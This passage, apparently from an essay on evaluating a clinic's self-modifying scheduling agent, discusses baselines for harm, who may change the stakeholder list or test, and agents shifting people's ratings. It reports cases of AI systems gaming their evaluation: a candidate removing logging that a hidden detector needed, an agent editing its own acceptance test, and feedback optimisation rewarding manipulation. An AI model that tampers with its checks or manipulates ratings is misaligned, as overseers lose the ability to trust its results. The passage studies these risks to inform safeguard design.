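Suppose the clinic first deployed its agent at (50, 50, 50) and has since adopted A, at (70, 55, 30). Without an agent, each party would have 40 points, as in the bargaining example. Who loses from the next change then depends on the baseline:

| Next version | Compared with the incumbent, A | Compared with the first version | Compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
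| Keep A | Nobody loses | Night staff lose 20 | Night staff lose 10 |
| B (52, 51, 50) | Management loses 18, patients lose 4 | Nobody loses | Nobody loses |
| C (60, 60, 48) | Management loses 10 | Night staff lose 2 | Nobody loses |

C therefore harms management, the night staff or nobody, although its scores are the same throughout.

The incumbent version is the easiest baseline to measure, but comparing against it leaves out earlier losses. Comparing against the first version includes them, but lets whoever supplied that version set the standard for every later one. If the agent had started at (60, 50, 20), A would count as a gain for every party.

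Comparing with a world without the agent comes closest to measuring the agent's effect on people. It is also lenient, since a version at (100, 100, 40) would pass even though the night staff would gain nothing. The clinic also has to estimate that world because nobody can observe it. Like the fallback in bargaining, the estimate can fall as the clinic comes to depend on the agent. If the estimate for the night staff falls to 25, A no longer appears to harm anyone. The clinic could prevent this by freezing the estimate at 40. But if a shortage of nurses would have pushed the night staff down to 30 anyway, the clinic would blame the agent for a loss it didn't cause.

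The choice of baseline matters most when a party joins the list late. Suppose the hospital would score 60 without the agent, but earlier updates have lowered its score to 45. If the clinic then adds the hospital and uses the incumbent agent as the baseline, the test protects only the score of 45. The hospital can block updates that would harm it further, but management can block any repair that would lower its own score.

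### Who may change the list or the test?

An agent that can edit its own acceptance test can make almost anything count as an improvement, for example by taking the night staff off the list. Pu and colleagues cite two experiments in which changes undermined an evaluation. One involved the Darwin Gödel Machine and tool hallucination, where an agent claims to have used a tool that it never ran. A candidate removed the logging that a hidden detector needed, but didn't correct the behaviour. In the other, an evaluation method changed together with the skills it was assessing. After the researchers removed the fixed reference points from a measure of report-writing, it passed almost every report.

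Forbidding all changes to the test would prevent this, but then the clinic could never add the hospital's interests to it. The agent would keep harming the hospital even after everyone had noticed the harm.

Pu and colleagues distinguish authorised changes in human goals from unauthorised drift, in which the system redefines success by itself. Cutting the night staff's weight from a third to a tenth could be either, since the new number is the same whether the staff agreed to it or the agent changed it in an update without telling them. They therefore separate which parts of a system may change from who may propose, approve, carry out, interrupt or revoke a change. They argue that a candidate may propose a new safeguard but should not be the only one to approve it. The candidate should also be unable to modify whatever gives final approval or can restore an earlier version. Pu and colleagues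 infer this from cases of tampering and say that any such arrangement still needs testing.

They also call for a procedure to authorise trade-offs when stakeholders' requirements conflict. This is harder than keeping the agent away from the test. Management could follow every formal step and still authorise a version of the test that leaves out the night staff. The night staff would then lose as much as they would from drift, although an authorised change is not drift. The clinic can't put the list to a vote either, because someone must first decide who votes. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Existing parties also have a reason to keep out anyone who might veto their gains.

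The clinic could make it easier to add a party than to remove one. Any affected group might be able to apply to an outside body, such as a regulator or an arbitrator, while removing a group would require that group's consent. The list would then tend to grow, and the agent could stall if every new party had a veto, so new parties might get a weight or a fixed protection instead. Whatever the procedure, Pu and colleagues recommend testing the same saved versions under both the old and new evaluations whenever the evaluation changes. The clinic could then tell whether a higher score came from a better rota or an easier evaluation.

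AI companies already decide whose interests count in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it should act on, from other people, whose interests it should still consider. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Anthropic asks Claude not to influence its own training in ways its principals would prohibit, and gives its own official processes the final say when principals disagree about safety. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users' instructions. It is also meant to prevent serious harm to users and others. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on the document and adopted some of the changes their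 answers suggested. In both cases outsiders' interests count, but the company decides how much, and outsiders cannot approve or block a revision.

### When the agent changes what people want

Even with a fair list of parties and a sensible baseline, we still have to choose how to measure people's interests, and an agent can affect that measure by affecting the people. Suppose the night staff gave the original rota a rating of 50 and rate A at 30 when it is introduced. A year later their shifts have not improved, but they have stopped making plans for their evenings, no longer expect any notice, and rate A at 52. By that rating, A is now better for them than the original rota was.

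The agent can do this without intending to. If it tries many versions and keeps those with the highest ratings after a few months, it will favour versions that lower people's expectations along with versions that serve them better. Pu and colleagues cite simulated conversations in which optimising for feedback rewarded manipulation, so feedback could improve without progress towards the authorised goal. Presentation also affects ratings. In PRISM, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating about 2.7 points higher, although length and the other style features Kirk and colleagues examined explained only about 6% of the variation. They add that people may want things that are bad for them, such as a model that seems more human than it is.

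Judging every version by the preferences people already had, much as Hibbard's design does, would remove the incentive to change those preferences. But people also change their minds for good reasons. Patients might rate video appointments at 40 before trying them and at 60 afterwards, having found that they no longer lose half a day to travel. A test that used the first rating, or required both ratings to exceed 50, would reject the appointments. A test that used only the second rating would accept them, but it would also accept A.

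The ratings alone can't distinguish these cases, so the clinic would have to find out why they changed. It could ask night staff at a similar clinic that had kept the original agent to rate both rotas, since A would not have lowered their expectations. It could also check the ratings against records of rest and late rota changes, as in the study proposed earlier. If the ratings rose while those records stayed the same or got worse, the clinic would have reason to suspect that people had only got used to the rota. But the records wouldn't prove this, because some staff may really have come to prefer working evenings.
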